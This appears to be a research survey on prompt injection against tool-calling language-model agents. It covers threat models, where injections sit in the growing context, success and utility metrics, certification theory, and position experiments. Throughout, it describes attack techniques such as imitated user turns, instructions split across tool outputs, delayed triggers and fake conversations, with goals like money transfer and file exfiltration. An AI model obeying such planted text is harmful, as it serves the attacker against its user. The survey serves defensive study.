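# Resisting prompt injections in the newest part of an AI agent's context

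## How an agent's context is built and which parts an attacker can write

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, which may open files, search a mailbox, browse the web or move money. The model writes a tool call, ordinary software executes it, and the result comes back as text that the model reads before deciding what to do next. Much of that text comes from strangers. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants there so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute this weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. Developers now train models to disregard planted instructions, but it is less clear whether that training protects everything the model reads or only the part of the context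 where the planted text appeared during training.

### The loop and the growing context

Many agents follow a design called ReAct. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes it as a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. The model's context is all the input it receives before its next output, and each cycle makes the context longer.

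In the AgentDojo test environment, a user asks a banking agent to "Read 'landlord-notices.txt' and make sure to adjust my rent payment accordingly". If the notice announces a new rent and mentions an email with a new payment reference, the agent has three things to do.

| Step | What the model reads | What it does | Tool output that joins the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, list of tools, user request | Opens the file | The landlord's notice |
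| 2 | All of the above, its own file call, the notice | Searches the mailbox | The landlord's email |
| 3 | All of the above, its own search, the email | Changes the payment | The bank's reply |

The model itself keeps no memory between steps. The software sends it the whole record each time, and unless a developer trims or summarises older material, the notice is still there when the agent gets to the payment. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, write the context before turn *j* as

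*c*<sub>j</sub> = ρ(σ, T, *u*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>j−1</sub>, *o*<sub>j−1</sub>)

Here σ is the system prompt, T the list of tools, *u* the user's request, each *a* an action of the agent and each *o* the tool output that followed it. The chat template ρ joins these parts into one sequence of tokens. At the payment step, *j* is 3, so the sequence contains the notice and the email as its two tool outputs.

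### Message roles and who can write in them

The chat template also marks each part with a role. The system role holds the developer's instructions, the user role holds the request, the assistant role holds the model's own earlier text and tool calls, and the tool role holds what the tools returned. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) relies on this separation and assumes that the software gives every message the correct role and that no text can break out of its message. An attacker can still imitate a break-out, for example by putting text in an email that looks like a new user turn. Role markers are themselves tokens, so the model has to learn in training what they mean, and nothing in the software forces it to treat a tool message only as data.

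Researchers largely agree on what an attacker can change. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker can alter material in the agent's environment but not the user's instruction, the system prompt or the model's parameters. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a command-line terminal, makes the same assumption. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the attacker cannot change the tools' code. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge differ more. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker knows the user's prompt and the chat template, whereas *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker knows neither what the user will type nor how the conversation is going.

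An attacker's text can affect an agent only if the agent reads it, so Mou and colleagues define an attack point as a free-text field with both a write path (some operation can change it) and a read path (some tool will later return it). The body of an email qualifies, unlike its timestamp. In the rent example, anyone who knows the user's email address can write into the mailbox, while the landlord and anyone else who can edit the file can change the notice. The bank's reply is mostly fixed wording, but it could carry an injection in a payment description that a third party wrote.

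Two other parts of the context, tool descriptions and the agent's own messages, are harder to classify. Tool descriptions sit near the top, beside the system prompt, but outside suppliers write some of them. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) places identical hostile text in either a tool's description or its output and compares the results. Outsiders don't write the agent's messages, but if the agent quotes a planted sentence in its plan, that sentence enters the assistant role and no longer looks like outside data.

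### Recent-only and whole-context injection

Both threat models concern tool outputs, but they differ in which outputs the attacker can write. At the payment step, a recent-only injection is in the newest tool output, the email, and everything before it is clean. A whole-context injection may be in the notice, the email or both. One step earlier, the two threat models are the same because the notice is the only tool output in the context. The difference between them grows as runs get longer. Mou and colleagues report an average of 15.56 steps per task in their benchmark, compared with 4.19 in AgentDojo. Before a fifteenth action, the context holds fourteen tool outputs, and a recent-only attacker can write only the newest.

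Recent-only injections are a subset of whole-context injections, so a model that resists all whole-context injections also resists recent-only ones. Resistance to recent-only injections does not guarantee resistance to other whole-context injections.

Some existing tests put hostile text only in the newest part of the context, while others also leave it in earlier parts, often without comment. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an older benchmark, InjecAgent, as one that feeds the model a single hostile piece of data as a tool output, so it can test only the recent-only case. AgentDojo's own sample attack puts its text in every available slot within the outputs of the tools that the user's task requires. Where a task has several such slots, the agent meets copies at different steps, and readers cannot tell from the final success rate which copy made the attack succeed.

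A model that resists an injection in the newest tool output may still follow it later, because the text stays in the context and the model reads it again at each later decision, when circumstances may suit the attacker better. For example, after looking for an email at step 2, the agent is about to move money at step 3, and a line about account numbers in the old notice has become relevant. Debenedetti and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2024, noting that an injection could tell an agent to wait for a task that calls for the right tools.

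### Position, injection step and age

"Where the injection sits" can mean three different things, and each can affect the result.

*Position within the text* is where the injection appears in the tool output that contains it, whether at the start, middle or end. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it as *M*/*N*, where *M* is the position of the injection's last token and *N* is the length of the tool output in tokens.

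The *injection step*, *s*, is the step of the run at which the agent first reads the injection. Each tool output has the number of the step that fetched it, so *s* is 1 for the notice and 2 for the email.

*Age at decision* is the number of steps between reading the injection and the action the attacker wants to change. If that action comes at step *t*, the age is *t* − *s* − 1. When the attacker targets the payment, an injection in the email has age 0 and one in the notice has age 1. A recent-only injection always has age 0 at the decision under attack.

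Each of the three can change while the other two stay the same. The fourth row below needs one more action, so suppose the bank responds to step 3 by asking for a confirmation code, and the agent goes to fetch it at step 4.

| Injection | Position | Injection step | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last line of the notice, targets the payment (step 3) | End | 1 | 1 |
| First line of the notice, targets the payment (step 3) | Start | 1 | 1 |
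| Last line of the notice, targets the very next action (step 2) | End | 1 | 0 |
| Last line of the email, targets the fetching of the code (step 4) | End | 2 | 1 |

The fourth row shows why experimenters find it hard to vary injection step and age separately. If the injection moves to a later step, the target must also move to keep the age at 1. Moving the injection from the notice to the email while keeping the payment as the target changes both variables, and also changes the kind of text from a file to an email. The kind of text has its own effect. Guo and colleagues kept the wording fixed and found that an agent running GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times more often on average in a documentation file than in a code or data file.

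Changing only an injection's age also has a drawback, because the attacker's wording usually has to change with it. Szczepaniak and colleagues built matched pairs of attacks with the same malicious goal, carrier document and tools, in which one version called for action at once and the other at a later turn. This design isolates the delayed form of the attack very well, but it does not separate the effect of a turn passing from the effect of the conditional phrasing that causes the delay.

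Researchers blur the terms further when they report results. Debenedetti and colleagues measure an injection's position within a tool's text, but describe their finding as one about the end of the model's context window. These positions are nearly the same when there is only one tool output, but they differ in the rent example. The last line of the notice is at the end of its own text, but somewhere in the middle of the context once a long email has arrived. Mou and colleagues distinguish more of the terms, testing the step at which the agent meets the injection separately from the injection's place among the fields of a tool response. However, they judge success from the final state of the environment, so an attack may take effect at any later step and the injection's age at that point can vary.

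### Attack success rate and utility

Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo's denominator is 629 security cases, each pairing one user task with one attacker goal. Other studies count differently, which can change the result. Rashidi divides by all 20 scenarios at each injection step, including runs that finish before the agent reaches the injection. When the injection was in the second tool output, the attack succeeded in 4 of 20 runs, or 20%. But 13 runs had ended before the agent reached the injection, so the attack succeeded in 4 of the 7 runs in which the agent read it, or 57%. Guo and colleagues try to avoid this problem in their coding tasks by using only files that the agent had opened in all three clean trial runs. Mou and colleagues score each attack by the share of automatic checks it passes, which allows partial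 success.

The success rate also depends as much on the attack as on the model. In one comparison by Debenedetti and colleagues, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 3.66% of cases when the injection was a bare "TODO" line and in 57.7% when it was presented as an important message from the user. These attacks were static, meaning they were fixed in advance. An adaptive attack, optimised against the particular model or defence, may succeed even more often.

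Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it on 97 user tasks without attacks, and again under attack, where the agent has to complete the task without harmful side effects. Utility and attack success need not add up to 100%, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, or fail at both.

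A low attack success rate means little unless it is reported with utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes. An agent that ignored every tool output would be safe from injections in those outputs, but it couldn't use them to find out the new rent. Weak agents can also look secure. In the 2024 AgentDojo results, Command-R+ had an attack success rate of 0.95%, but it solved only about a quarter of the user tasks when there was no attack. Defences can lower utility along with attack success. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one version of a Llama model that reached 0% attack success on AgentDojo, but its utility fell from 59.8% to 15.5%. When Dhouib and colleagues tested the filter PromptGuard 2 on a Gemma model, attack success fell from 39.5% to 16.1%. Utility without attacks stayed at 84.5%, but utility under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%.

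Telling a model to ignore all instructions in tool outputs would therefore stop it from completing some legitimate tasks. The bank's request for a confirmation code is an instruction in a tool output, and the agent has to follow it to do what the user asked. Dhouib and colleagues collected seven harmless tasks with similar instructions, such as a tool asking for a code or naming a step that had to come first. The undefended Gemma model completed all seven. It left four unfinished after one kind of defensive training and all seven after another. They chose the tasks to illustrate the failure, so the counts don't show how common it is in practice.

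This complicates the definition of good behaviour. Chen and colleagues treat external content as data that carries no instructions. Dhouib and colleagues say the defended model should behave on an attacked context as the undefended model would on the clean one, with the same chances of finishing the user's task and of fulfilling the attacker's goal. The second standard fits the bank's request better, although a model that meets it will also make the undefended model's mistakes.

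If hostile text appears only in the newest tool output during training, a model may learn that tool messages have no authority to replace the user's request, which would protect it against both the notice and the email. Or it may learn to reject text because of its position rather than who wrote it. It might then reject the bank's request for a code, which is new and legitimate, and still obey a planted line in the notice two steps back. These two models could have the same attack success rate on a test that places injections only in the newest output, so the test may not show whether resistance carries over to the rest of the context.

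## What the order of the input implies in theory

We can partly determine without experiments whether resistance carries over to the rest of the context, because part of the answer depends only on which contexts each guarantee covers and how a language model processes text in order.

### The two sets of attacks

Before its *j*-th action, the agent has read the tool outputs *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>j−1</sub>, one after each earlier action. Dhouib and colleagues define an injection by a hostile string, the turn whose tool output will contain it, and the string's position in that output. The legitimate text before and after the string stays unchanged.

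Let *R*<sub>j</sub> be the set of contexts an attacker can produce by altering only the newest output, *o*<sub>j−1</sub> (the recent-only case). Let *W*<sub>j</sub> be the set an attacker can produce by altering any number of the outputs (the whole-context case). Both sets include the clean context, since the attacker may alter nothing.

Published threat models use different sets. In *PIPETTE* (2026), the attacker can replace selected observations but cannot change the system prompt, the user's task or the agent's past actions, so the set is *W*<sub>j</sub>. *AgentVisor* (2026) separates the history from the newly retrieved content and puts the injection in the new content, so its set is close to *R*<sub>j</sub>. In *AgentDrift* (2026), the attacker controls one observation somewhere in the run, which falls between the two.

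An attacker cannot edit the agent's earlier messages but can influence them, because the agent wrote each one after reading the outputs before it. So in a real run, a context in *W*<sub>j</sub> contains what the agent wrote after reading the hostile text, which may differ from what it would have written in a clean run.

### Why whole-context resistance is the stronger property

A model resists a set of contexts if its next action serves the user, and not the attacker, in every one of them. Every context in *R*<sub>j</sub> is also in *W*<sub>j</sub>, so a model that resists *W*<sub>j</sub> also resists *R*<sub>j</sub>.

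A low average attack success rate over the whole context, unlike a low rate in every part of it, doesn't guarantee a low rate in the newest part. For example, if a test uses fourteen tool outputs and places one injection in each of them equally often, a model with an overall attack success rate of 2% could be following 28% of the injections in the newest output and none of the others.

The converse fails even for perfect resistance. A model that obeys commands only in older tool outputs is a counterexample. At the payment step of the rent example, it ignores every planted line in the landlord's email, which is the newest output, so it resists all of *R*<sub>3</sub>. But it follows a planted line in the notice, which is an older output, and that context is in *W*<sub>3</sub>. Experiments are needed to find out whether training actually produces such models.

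A whole-context attacker can also split an instruction between outputs. The notice might list a "refunds account", and the email might say that this month's rent goes to the refunds account. Neither text contains the full instruction, so a model could resist each one alone and still follow the two together. With fourteen tool outputs in the context, the whole-context attacker can choose which ones to contaminate in 16,383 ways (2<sup>14</sup> − 1), while the recent-only attacker has one option.

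### Why the guarantee does not carry over to the next step

Resisting injections only in the newest part of the context may not be enough, even though every injection is new at some point and the danger seems to be over if the model resists it then.

At step 2 of the rent example, the notice is the only tool output, so *R*<sub>2</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are the same set. Suppose the notice contains an injection, and the model resists it and searches the mailbox as it should. The injection is still in the context when the email arrives at step 3. That context is outside *R*<sub>3</sub>, which requires the notice to be clean, so the recent-only guarantee no longer applies, even if the email is harmless.

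Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, call this attack persistence and conclude that longer runs give an attacker more chances.

An injection's overall chance of success depends on the limit guaranteed at each decision. If it succeeds with probability at most ε at every decision, it succeeds at least once in *T* decisions with probability at most *T*ε. For ε = 1% and fourteen decisions, that limit is 14%, or about 13% if the decisions are independent. They probably aren't, since a model that has just rejected an instruction may go on rejecting it. Both figures require a limit at all fourteen decisions. A recent-only guarantee provides one only for the first, and an attacker can write an injection that takes effect at a later decision.

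Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, faced a similar problem earlier. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) pointed out that proving robustness step by step gives no useful guarantee for the whole episode if the proof fails at even one step. Proofs designed for one fixed input have another weakness, because an attacker can choose each disturbance after seeing the earlier steps. Kumar, Levine and Feizi instead certified the total reward, with a limit on the combined size of all disturbances. In the worst case they constructed, the attacker uses the entire limit at the first step.

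The proof concerns random noise added to numerical observations, so it does not show that the first tool output is the most dangerous place for a planted sentence. A language agent is also worse off in one respect, because its model receives the old hostile text again, word for word, whereas the agent in the proof chose each action from the current observation.

### What would repair the argument, and at what cost

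The step-by-step argument works if the history is clean each time a new tool output arrives, because the context then always belongs to *R*<sub>j</sub> and the recent-only guarantee applies again. The history includes the agent's own messages, so the guarantee must cover everything the model writes. A model could make the right tool call and still copy an injected line into its plan.

The simplest fix is to delete each tool output once the agent has acted on it, but the agent may need that information later. If the software deletes the notice after step 2, the agent no longer has the new rent at step 3 unless it wrote the figure down.

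Deleting old context can also help. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), agents that itemised expenses in a business application did better with only the last five tool calls than with the full history. The paper attributes this to old responses that described outdated states of the form. This was a single workflow, though. A window of five calls also still contains four older outputs, so the model would need to resist an injection in any of the five. In *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) derived robustness guarantees for models that process a stream of data through a sliding window. The guarantees apply to average performance over a stream of any length. They tested speech detection and human activity recognition, where the model makes no plans that could preserve an attack's influence after the attack has left the window.

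Deletion also adds computing time. Agent software can keep a prompt cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed so that they can be reused at the next step. Any change to earlier text makes the stored results unusable from that point on. For this reason, *CTXAgent* (2026), a system in which the agent manages its own context, instructs the agent not to rewrite its context after every step, even though the security argument would require it to do so.

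A less drastic fix is to replace each output with a short note, as the model in *CTXAgent* can do after acting on a result. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives a reason to let the model read the output first: earlier selection may leave out evidence nobody expected. But the model then writes the note with any hostile text still in its context. If the note repeats the planted instruction, that instruction stays in context in the agent's own words after the software deletes the original.

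Developers could also put a detector in front of the model to strip hostile passages from each output. The argument then holds only if the detector catches every injection. Wen and colleagues note that attackers can evade detectors and that false alarms remove text the agent needs, including legitimate instructions from third parties.

AgentSys keeps raw tool outputs away from the main agent. A worker agent makes each tool call in a separate context and returns only values in a fixed format, which ordinary code checks. In the AgentSys paper's tests, this isolation alone left an attack success rate of 2.19%. The full system, which adds further checks, had a rate of 0.78% on AgentDojo. When there was no attack, it completed 64.36% of user tasks, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent, so the protection did not visibly reduce utility on that benchmark. However, a correctly formatted value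 can still be false, such as a wrong account number taken from an attacker's email. The fixed format may also have no room for a fact that turns out to matter.

The remaining repair leaves the hostile text in place and requires the model to give each possible next action the same probability as it would in the clean context, wherever the injections sit. The probabilities for its first action are then the same as in a clean run, and by induction so are those for the whole sequence of actions. If the injections instead change the probability of any set of next actions by at most δ at each step, they change the probability of any outcome by at most *T*δ over *T* steps.

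This works because the condition already covers the whole context. Dhouib and colleagues set a condition of this sort as their standard for a defended model. They train towards it but do not prove that a trained model meets it. Their training examples also follow the actions of a clean run, so they include old injections but not plans that an old injection has already distorted.

### What early and late text can reach

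The order of the context also limits how text can act inside the model. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that represent each token by an internal state, a list of numbers that every layer updates with information from other tokens. Under causal attention, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analyse a simplified version of the update, in which the state of token *i* after layer *t* is

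*x*<sub>i</sub><sup>(t+1)</sup> = Σ<sub>k ≤ i</sub> *A*<sub>ik</sub><sup>(t)</sup> *x*<sub>k</sub><sup>(t)</sup> *W*<sup>(t)</sup>

The weight *A*<sub>ik</sub> sets how much token *i* draws on token *k*, and *W* is a matrix the model learned in training. The sum stops at *i*, so later tokens can't affect the result. This is true at every layer.

At the payment step, a planted line in the email therefore leaves the internal states of the system prompt, the user's request and the notice exactly as they were. A planted line in the notice can change the state of everything after it, including the agent's search call and the legitimate parts of the email. (The same property makes late attacks cheaper to search for in adversarial training, because the developer can reuse the stored states of the earlier text.)

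An early injection can also affect the agent through the plans it writes. Deleting the notice and recomputing the states removes the hostile text's direct influence, but anything the agent wrote in its plan because of the notice remains.

Causal attention also offers a reason why resistance might carry over. As long as the software leaves the earlier text unchanged, the planted line in the notice has the same internal states at step 3 as at step 2. If the model resisted at step 2 because it had encoded the line as data without authority, that encoding is still there when the email arrives. But the model might instead resist when it chooses its next action, by giving little weight to commands in the block of text just before it. At step 3 that block is the email, so the model would no longer discount the planted line. Both mechanisms would produce the same behaviour on a fresh injection, so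 a recent-only test cannot distinguish them.

Some theoretical work goes further and asks how strongly each position influences the output. Wu and colleagues treat attention as a network of paths. An early token reaches a late one directly and also through the tokens in between, so its share of the paths grows with the number of layers. In their idealised model, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers goes to infinity. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for a model in which every token attends equally to itself and all tokens before it. After *H* layers, the influence of text at relative position *x* (0 at the start of the prompt, 1 at the end) is

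ρ<sub>H</sub>(*x*) = (ln(1/*x*))<sup>H−1</sup> / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer, every position in the prompt has equal influence. With two layers, text a tenth of the way in has about 22 times as much influence as text nine tenths of the way in.

These figures do not describe a working model, because both calculations leave out residual connections, which add each layer's result to the token's existing state so that the token keeps much of its own content. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes them and finds that influence is often U-shaped, high at both ends of the input and low in the middle, so the start need not dominate. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions of the measured influence had about 85% less error than those of the attention-only calculation. Wu and colleagues also found that positional encodings, the part of the model that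 registers word order, can counteract the bias toward the start by favouring nearby tokens within each layer.

A U-shaped pattern would not especially favour an old injection in an agent's context, because the system prompt and the user's request occupy the start, and an old tool output usually ends up somewhere in the middle. A sentence can also influence a model without being obeyed, since the model may use it heavily to recognise it as an attack.

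Causal attention does not make late injections safe, because the model computes its next action from the state at the end of the context, which can draw on every earlier token. *AgentDrift* makes this explicit in its notation, where each action depends on the observation just before it. An injection in an email that the agent reads after the user's request can change what the model does in response, even though it cannot change how the model encoded that request. Causal attention determines which parts of the computation an injection can affect, but experiments are needed to measure how often models follow one.

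### Counting the places where hostile text can sit

The number of possible placements affects how hard it is to prove that a defence works. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) analyses this for jailbreaks, in which a user adds hostile tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter will miss it. The tokens can be added as a suffix at the end, as an insertion, which is one block anywhere in the prompt, or as an infusion, which scatters them at arbitrary points. Each of these is a special case of the next.

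Their procedure, erase-and-check, works on the suffix case as follows. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then erases one token from the end and runs the filter again, then two tokens, and so on up to a maximum *d*. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the whole prompt harmful. When the attacker has added no more than *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions must be the original request. The procedure is therefore at least as likely to flag the attacked prompt as the filter is to flag the original. Kumar and colleagues state this as a theorem:

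E[erase-and-check(*P* + α)] ≥ E[is-harmful(*P*)] for every hostile string α of at most *d* tokens,

where *P* is the harmful request and E the average over a set of such requests. Their filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of harmful requests without any hostile tokens, so 92% is also the guaranteed rate under attack.

The same reasoning and guaranteed rate apply to insertions and infusions, but the procedure has to check more versions of the prompt. For example, the procedure might receive a prompt of 100 tokens, of which at most 20 are hostile.

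| Where the hostile tokens may be | Versions to check, including the unmodified prompt | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1 + 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + (100 + 99 + … + 81) | 1,811 |
| Scattered | Every choice of 0 to 20 tokens out of 100 | about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

The middle row is the sum of 100 possible blocks of one token, 99 of two, and so on to 81 of twenty. At a million checks per second, the last row would take about 22 million years. Measured times grow in the same way on a small scale. With a faster filter and safe prompts averaging about 14 tokens, erase-and-check took 0.30 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds with up to two erased and 28.11 seconds with up to six.

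The attacker's choices grow along with the number of cases the defender must check. An attacker who adds exactly 20 tokens to an 80-token prompt has one way to place them at the end, 81 ways to place them as a block, and about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> ways to scatter them, not counting the choice of words.

A recent-only injection resembles a suffix only roughly, because legitimate text may follow it in the newest output. A single injection anywhere in the context resembles an insertion. If the attacker contaminates both the notice and the email, the attack most closely matches the case of several inserted blocks. Kumar and colleagues show that the number of versions in that case grows as (*nd*)<sup>k</sup>, where *n* is the length of the prompt, *d* is the maximum length of each block, and *k* is the number of blocks. Two blocks of up to 20 tokens in a 100-token prompt give on the order of 4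 million versions.

An attacker can write only in an agent's tool outputs, so the defender could erase whole outputs instead of single tokens and have far fewer versions to check. With fourteen outputs, there would be 2 versions if only the newest output may be hostile, 15 if any one output may be, and 16,384 if any combination may be.

Even with fewer versions, the certificate would not be valid for prompt injection. It relies on the original request being harmful, so that the filter recognises it once the hostile tokens are removed. In a prompt injection the original context is harmless, so removing the planted text leaves nothing for the filter to flag. Kumar and colleagues state that they do not certify harmless prompts against being made to look harmful, because a user would have little reason to do this. A third party who can write into a tool output might have a reason, if only to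 stop the agent from working.

They also compare their method with a majority vote over the shortened versions. A vote is a more natural model for agents because it does not depend on one side being harmful, but it tolerates only shorter attacks. Erasing up to 20 tokens from the end can certify against a hostile suffix of at most 10 tokens, because a longer one could spoil half of the votes.

Later certificates have changed the assumptions. The guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defence that applies random changes to a prompt, assumed that changing enough characters always breaks an attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that this breaks the attack with high probability. For agents, *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) certifies the agent's actions. Its guarantee holds only under its stated assumptions, and the paper does not test it against a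 fully adaptive attacker on a live model.

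## Experiments that move an injection within one tool output

The simplest way to measure how an injection's position affects its success is to move it within one tool output without changing its wording. In the rent example, this would mean putting the same sentence at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the landlord's email. In several studies, injections near the end succeeded most often, but the size of the advantage varied widely and its cause is unclear.

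### The pattern in AgentDojo

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that injections near the end of a tool output were the most effective, with an average success rate of up to 70% against GPT-4o.

AgentDojo has fixed slots for hostile text, such as one review of a hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues got this result by comparing slots that happened to lie at different positions, not by moving injections. Those slots also differ in the surrounding text, the user's task and the attacker's goal.

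Their measure of position uses the injection's last token, which adds another complication. An 80-token injection in a 100-token output has a position of at least 0.8 wherever it starts, so a high value can mean that the attacker wrote most of the output. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 92% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this may be because the attacker controls a large share of the tool outputs. That share could also explain some of the apparent advantage of placing an injection at the end.

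### The same wording at the start, middle and end

Guo and colleagues ran the controlled version of this experiment. They define a "surface" as any place in the agent's environment that can hold text, such as a README file, a calendar entry or a Slack message. Their three testbeds contain 30 user tasks and 36 surfaces.

| Testbed | User tasks | Surfaces | Attacker goals | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
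| Tool use | 10 | 13 | 12 | Transfer money to the attacker |
| Coding | 10 | 19 | 7 | Save a list of every file for later collection |
| Workflow | 10 | 4 | 5 | Spread a phishing notice to colleagues |

The researchers made the tasks long so that the agent would read many surfaces. Each tool-use task joins six to eight AgentDojo tasks, and each coding task joins two to five tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. They placed the same hostile text at the start, middle or end of one surface at a time.

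Scripts judged whether each attack succeeded, and Guo and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent had read the injection. This may overstate the success rate of injections at the end of a long file, because runs in which the agent reads only the top and never sees the injection are excluded.

| Testbed | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
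| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

Injections at the end had the highest success rate in all three testbeds, but the gap was large only in tool use. In coding, the rate was 0.4 percentage points higher at the end than at the start, too little to matter. The workflow rate more than doubled from start to end, but from a very low base. If every task exposed all four surfaces and each combination ran once, each position had 200 runs, with about 5 successes at the start and 11 at the end. Chance could produce a difference of that size, and Guo and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these rates.

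The clearest result comes from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, because GPT-5.4 followed only 0.3% of the injections in the tool-use testbed, leaving almost no successes to compare by position. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed at most 2.6% of the injections in every testbed. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 67.0% of the coding injections and would have allowed a better comparison, but the published position rates cover only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

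A low attack success rate with one fixed wording doesn't show that a model is safe. Guo and colleagues also trained a small language model to write injections and choose where to put them, using GPT-4o as the target. Its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of 30 test cases. Three standard wordings in the same places never succeeded, so the attacks worked because of the new wording. One successful injection imitated a new user turn, restated the user's real task and added the attacker's goal as an extra step.

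### The effect of the kind of file

The kind of file affected how often attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded much more than the injection's position in the file did. The table gives the success rates for the two coding goals that attacks achieved most often. The second goal was to add a database query that outsiders could hijack, a flaw known as SQL injection.

| Where the injection was | List every file | Add the unsafe query |
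|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% |

The other five goals never succeeded in more than 17% of runs on any kind of file.

Guo and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents treat some parts of their environment as more authoritative than others. That is plausible, since README and TODO files normally contain instructions for whoever works on a project. However, every coding task began by asking the agent to look through the project, including any documentation it came across. The user's request may therefore have given those files some of their authority.

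The most vulnerable surfaces also differed between models. In tool use, GPT-4o was most susceptible to injections in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most susceptible to those in shared documents and calendar entries.

The kind of surface matters even when the injection's position is fixed. Guo and colleagues kept every injection at the end but moved it from a randomly chosen surface to whichever available kind had been most vulnerable in earlier runs. The attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 25.6% to 34.7% on one test set and from 38.8% to 77.1% on another.

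### Long documents, response fields and random positions

In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested injection positions in much longer texts. For each task, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 100 synthetic documents, each in a single call with no tools or later steps. The injection was written as a message from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser or a senior engineer, and demanded a favourable result.

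| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

With 100 documents per task, sampling error can reach almost 10 points in either direction, so the differences for email could be due to chance. The 34-point rise for code review is too large to be explained that way. Almost all of that rise comes between the front and the middle, so these results show more clearly that the front position is weak than that the end position is strong.

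In papers, Liu and colleagues put the injection in the introduction, the methodology or the conclusion. In CVs, they put it in the education section, the work experience or a footnote. Moving the injection therefore changed the text around it as well as its distance from the end.

A tool response often contains several fields that an attacker can write to. Mou and colleagues put the injection in the last of these fields, the second-last or a random one, and found that attacks succeeded more often in later fields. Position may not fully explain this, because fields also have different purposes, and a model might treat a comment differently from a title wherever it appears. The wording may also have varied, because although they kept the attack strategy fixed, a language model in their system writes the hostile text for each environment.

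*TopicAttack* (2025) tests a more elaborate injection, a made-up conversation that leads gradually from the document's subject to the attacker's instruction. Most of its experiments put injections at the end of a retrieved passage, but one put them at random positions. The tasks were single-answer questions, with 900 examples.

| Model and defence | Attack | At the end | At random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
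| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with outside text marked as data | Combination of older tricks | 88.3% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with outside text marked as data | Made-up conversation | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4.1, undefended | Made-up conversation | 100.0% | 99.4% |

The older attack's success rate fell six points when it was placed at random positions rather than at the end, while the made-up conversation's rate fell very slightly or rose. Position may matter less when the wording is strong, although any advantage from being at the end would be hard to see with rates this close to 100%. Some random positions would also have been near the end.

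### Recency and other explanations

Guo and colleagues suggest a recency effect, in which text at the end has more influence because it is closer to the agent's next action. A defence called sandwiching gives this idea some support. It repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, so the injection is no longer the last instruction the model reads. In the *TopicAttack* experiments, sandwiching cut the success rate of the older combined attack on GPT-4.1 from 98.3% to 16.2%. But sandwiching also states the user's request twice, and the extra emphasis may help as much as the order.

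Attackers can partly counter the effect of text that follows an injection by telling the model how to treat it. The made-up conversation ends with a reminder that the model need not follow any instructions that appear later. When the experimenters removed this reminder, the attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the sandwich defense fell from 72.7% to 46.8% on one dataset.

Recency does not explain all the results. It predicts that injections in code review succeed more often at the end than in the middle, but Liu and colleagues found a difference of only two points. It also predicts a clearer advantage for the end position in the coding testbed than the results show.

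In a long agent run, the advantage of placing an injection late in a tool output should also fade once the next output arrives, so it would help the attacker mainly at the agent's next decision.

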